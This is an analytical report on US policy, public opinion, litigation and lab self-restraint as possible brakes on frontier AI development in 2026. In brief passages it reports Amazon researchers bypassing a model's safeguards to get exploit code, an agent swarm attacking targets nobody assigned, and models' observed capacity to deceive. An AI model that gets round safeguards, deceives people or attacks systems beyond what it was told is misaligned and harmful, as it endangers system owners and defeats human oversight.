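Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government acted much more forcefully. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model: Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards, getting it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

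On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, effective immediately, requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

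On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Access to Fable returned on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

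This delay in access is well documented, and part of it affected research. The letter covered foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic in the US. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), they could not use Mythos 5 again until they received an exemption two weeks later. Nobody has published an estimate of how much work was lost. But even if all research at Anthropic had stopped for the full 18 days, the lag would have been about a tenth of the six-month threshold, and the other labs were still working.

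The precedent may matter more than the lost days. Commerce stopped a leading model within hours, without a new law or a public hearing, and its legal theory could apply to much more. Mayer Brown warns that on a broad reading, a lab might need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain its AI infrastructure, even inside the US. Frontier labs employ many such people, so such a requirement could disrupt training itself.

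Courts may reject the legal theory behind the order. The department had long told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Just Security notes that the government never published the order, and that some observers suspected the government of targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply-chain risk.

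Labs still became more cooperative. On 26 June, at the government's request, another developer launched its new models only to a small group of partners. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised officials earlier access to powerful models, staff to help test them and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The company didn't say how large that allocation would be, so it is impossible to tell whether it would noticeably reduce the compute left for developing new models.

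### An accord without a veto

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them and have a board committee review the results. The companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text allowed that some of the steps might later become law. Earlier that day, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

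The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. The White House said these controls should stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways" (Reuters, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold their board reviews by the same date.

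Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who finds a serious problem can report it to the board, but the accord doesn't require the company to stop training. The controls could affect internal deployment, since a model can break into other systems before its release. Whether the controls cause any delay will depend on standards that each company sets for itself.

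### China approves chatbots, not training runs

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public and exempt research and development not offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, regulators test the model's answers, largely for political content, and can withhold approval.

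Waiting for regulatory approval has delayed releases in China. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, once regulators had approved it. Baidu meanwhile kept developing the underlying model and announced Ernie 4.0 in October, seven weeks after the public launch.

The US-China talks in the autumn of 2026 didn't commit either country to slowing AI development. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump said days later that he hadn't wanted to do anything more, "because we're leading". After he and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice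 of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Such an agreement would not limit what AI systems either country could train.

### A bill to stop development

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a far more drastic bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), labs would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

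The definitions in Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* are very broad. They include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A regulator could argue that this covers models already on sale. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, which researchers have already observed in existing models. Courts might spend years deciding which systems were legal.

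The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to hold labs to their own promises to stop if they couldn't develop AI safely. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Others in the industry told Casar they opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants a verifiable deal with China, preferred "a more measured approach".

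If the bill passed, a delay in setting up the department would lengthen the pause, because labs would have to wait for its rules. But Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much weaker AI laws. If it hasn't passed by early January 2027, it will lapse with that Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto it until January 2029. A new president who supported it would then have about five months to get it through Congress for it to cause a six-month lag by the end of that year.

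### Rationing compute for research

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by AI Futures Project in August 2026, proposes ways to limit the development of better AI products while leaving existing ones on sale. One option is for labs to spend at least 70% of their compute on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The group assumes that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly.

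The effect could be large. Suppose a lab now spends half its compute on research and training, and the rule reduces the useful share to 10%. If the compute for this work had been doubling every nine months, that 80% cut would set it back by about 21 months. If labs complied and progress roughly followed compute, a rule in force from the start of 2028 would easily cause a six-month lag by the end of 2029.

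Compliance is the difficult part. A lab could pay another company to generate training data with its models and then buy the data back, or it could train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both. It also expects regulators to struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so it wants labs to publish their safety work. A lab that passed off capabilities research as safety research would then bear the full cost and have to share the results with its competitors. But full publication could expose trade secrets, and a lab might avoid that by running its safety experiments on outdated methods, from which it would learn less about its best models.

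Another option is to let labs use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This targets recursive self-improvement directly. The delay would be small if AI speeds up research only slightly, but much larger if AI comes to do most of the research. Auditors would need to see how labs use their models every day and decide what counts as AI research. Fixing a bug in a training program presumably would count. Labs also need their newest models for safety tests, and exempting those tests would create loopholes.

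The group proposes that third-party auditors work inside the labs with almost the same access as employees. It thinks the US government could require some form of pacing with almost no preparation, although some of the proposals may need Congress to act, and so may creating an agency with the power to compel audits. Its members disagree about whether aggressive limits should begin now, but they all want them once AI can fully automate programming. Their median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030, so limits introduced only then could easily come too late to affect AI development in 2029.

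Unless China adopted similar rules, these American rules could delay frontier AI by about a year at most. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because it would have no newer American models to distil. A one-year delay would still be twice the six-month threshold, and a president who wanted to impose such rules might not have to wait for a new law, given how quickly the Commerce Department acted against Fable.

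## Whether public opposition has changed elections, construction or company plans

A president is more likely to want rules like these if voters do. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. That opinion can slow the labs only if it changes who governs, where companies can build, what data they can train on, or what the labs choose to do.

### Many want slower AI, but few vote on it

AP-NORC asked 2,140 US adults in late September whether AI in the country was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In the poll, 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 points. "Too fast" was the choice of 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely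 or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, which is awkward for politicians who rely on the argument that the US is in an AI race with China.

Ipsos similarly found earlier in the year that more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats wanted AI development to slow down (techyes, 2026). But the firm's lead pollster added that AI wasn't near the top of people's minds, "at least not yet".

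Other surveys support this. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in May which issue Congress should make its top priority, and 1% chose AI. In July, Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, and economic issues led by a wide margin. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% of the senior congressional staff surveyed named inflation as one of the three issues that would matter most to voters, and 6% named AI or data centres.

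These surveys all came before the labs' warnings in September, so AI may well have mattered more by election day. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January but found that it had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but it's doubtful that AI won them the election. Five weeks earlier, AP-NORC had found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy told Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, that voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI", and they may have been.

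Senate Democrats have promised to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Parthasarathy thinks some Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that Trump wants to sign.

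Even then, the rules might not affect the pace of development. Parthasarathy expects Democrats to focus on national security and on AI systems breaking into banks and government networks, and perhaps to pass a privacy law. The new Democratic majority could have more effect by making it harder to preempt state laws, so states will probably remain free to pass stricter ones.

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on opposite sides of the campaign. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Wins and losses by such groups are weak evidence of what voters think of AI, because many of their advertisements are about immigration or loyalty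 to Trump.

### Fights over data centres

Opposition to data centres has had more tangible results. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. That was roughly as much as in all of 2025. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), but this was still more than half of the large projects the group began tracking that quarter. The AI intelligence company 10a Labs runs the count.

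Both totals combine blocked projects with delayed ones. The group counted them separately in its first report, which covered 2023 to early 2025. Opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. If the proportions were the same in the first half of 2026, about $56 billion of the $198 billion was blocked.

A blocked project may also come back in another form. Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue in August 2025. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. Other blocked projects might not have been built anyway, since developers often apply for power in several places before choosing one.

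Politicians have started to respond. Data Center Watch counted more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums. Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres on the November ballot in 10 states, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The next county can still approve data centres after a local ban, but a moratorium in a state with a lot of cheap power would be much harder to avoid.

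The $198 billion in projects contested over six months is a large sum even for this industry. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion between them that year, mostly on AI infrastructure. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the value of a contested project may cover many years of construction.

How much public opposition slows frontier AI depends partly on whether labs are short of chips or of powered buildings. A company that loses a site can install its chips elsewhere, unless it has no other powered building to put them in. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his company was short of powered buildings and had chips it couldn't plug in. With compute doubling every nine months, a lasting loss of a tenth of it would set a lab back by about six weeks, and a loss of a quarter by a little under four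 months. A six-month lag would take a much larger loss, and a lab could protect its training runs by giving customers less compute. But many of the sites that companies lost in 2026 wouldn't have opened until 2027 or 2028, so most of the effect is still to come.

### Copyright suits

Writers, publishers and record companies can sue AI labs over their training data. US copyright law lets a court forbid further infringement and order the destruction of infringing copies. If a court decided that training on protected works without permission was illegal, a lab would have to leave those works out of its next training run or pay for them. If the court decided that a trained model contained copies, it could make the lab withdraw the model. Damages can reach $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes. Patel and Han found that better data accounts for much of the recent progress in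 pretraining, so a broad ban on using protected works without permission could slow further progress.

Labs have mostly paid to resolve copyright disputes. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. In September Anthropic agreed to settle the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. It had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. It announced $13 billion in new investment the same month.

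Other courts were less clear:

- Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days after Alsup's decision, but only because the authors had made the wrong arguments. He thought that training would often be illegal where it flooded the market with competing works.
- Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence in February 2025. Ross had used a competitor's legal summaries to build a rival search tool, which is some distance from training a general model.
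- The High Court in London decided in November 2025 that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because it didn't store them.
- A Munich court decided the same month that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and that this was infringement.

The Munich court's reasoning is the most dangerous for the labs because it treats the model itself as a copy, but a lab can filter out the nine songs in that case. None of these rulings stopped a training run, and under Judge Alsup's ruling, labs can easily obey the law by buying the books and scanning them.

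### The labs ask for limits

The labs' leaders became much more supportive of regulation in 2026. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block the release of dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, in case they were needed later, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

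On 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked for a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had told them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every lab, agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking coordination with China. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

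Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call, and that Musk and Nadella indicated agreement. Trump called the labs' concerns "a hoax" and said the US had to stay ahead of China. Sacks told the labs that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

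On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had, a little. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but sets out five principles for a federal law. As Stanton summarises them, labs would have to:

1. assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and disclose serious incidents;
2. submit models to mandatory testing by the government or licensed organisations;
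3. give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have;
4. observe a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement;
5. accept rules on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the second principle, the government could block training and internal deployment as well as commercial release. This power would go well beyond what Amodei wanted in June and would cover the stages where a delay matters most. He also wants states to be free to go further in most areas, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

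### What Anthropic's own delays amount to

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks and used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also held back full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones.

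Lotz quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a substantial commercial risk for Anthropic, but the effect on the frontier is smaller, especially if OpenAI or Google takes the lead in the meantime.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. If it finishes such a model every 120 days, the wait would lengthen the cycle by 12% if all progress stopped for those two weeks. Progress won't stop, because researchers can keep using the previous model. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, the Straits Times reports. Two weeks without any AI would therefore delay progress by about seven days, or 6% of the cycle.

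Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The same assumptions give these lags by the end of 2029:

| Wait after each model | In force from | Lag if progress stops during the wait | Lag if progress continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Start of 2027 | 3.8 months | 2.0 months |
| 60 days | Start of 2028 | 8.0 months | 4.8 months |
| 90 days | Start of 2028 | 10.3 months | 6.5 months |

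The last column is probably too high for current models, because researchers would lose only the newest one. It could be too low by 2028 if AI is doing most of the research by then and each new model is much better at it. In either case, the 14-day wait can't produce a six-month lag, though a legal requirement of 90 days might.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the gap between the two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return. Delaying each generation by fourteen days would then give humanity 84 more days. He thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do.

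### Whose interests pacing serves

Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Sacks repeated his charge of self-interest and added that the labs faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. From the other side of the debate, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. All of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead at the time and did not delay its stock market listing. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent, because they would work beside people earning several times as much and would eventually apply for the same jobs.

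This is partly true, because a limit that binds every lab equally helps whichever one is in front. But a self-serving rule can still slow AI, and Anthropic made a real sacrifice by postponing a training run while its competitors carried on. The stronger objection is that Anthropic can change its mind. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if it couldn't make its models safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment, arguing that stopping while others raced ahead wouldn't make anyone safer. The 14-day wait is an "experiment", and investors who bought shares in November may not like a longer wait.

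Google DeepMind has supported a slowdown in general terms. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined in, which few people expect to happen soon. In September he again supported a slowdown that was coordinated.

### How much of this is public pressure?

Public opposition probably did little to change Amodei's mind about slowing down AI development. His two reasons were faster progress and misbehaving agents, neither of which concerns voters. Public opinion also hasn't shifted enough to explain the change. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 72% of American voters already wanted to slow AI development. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

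Public pressure may still work indirectly. Labs that expect a stricter Congress have a reason to propose rules they find acceptable, and news of public opposition may have influenced the employees who signed the July letter. It's hard to tell how much either effect mattered.

Public influence is easier to see in Anthropic's promise to cover the electricity price increases its data centres cause. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic worries about AI, which covering higher electricity bills won't settle. The promise costs Anthropic money, but if it makes neighbours less likely to object, it could help the company build faster.
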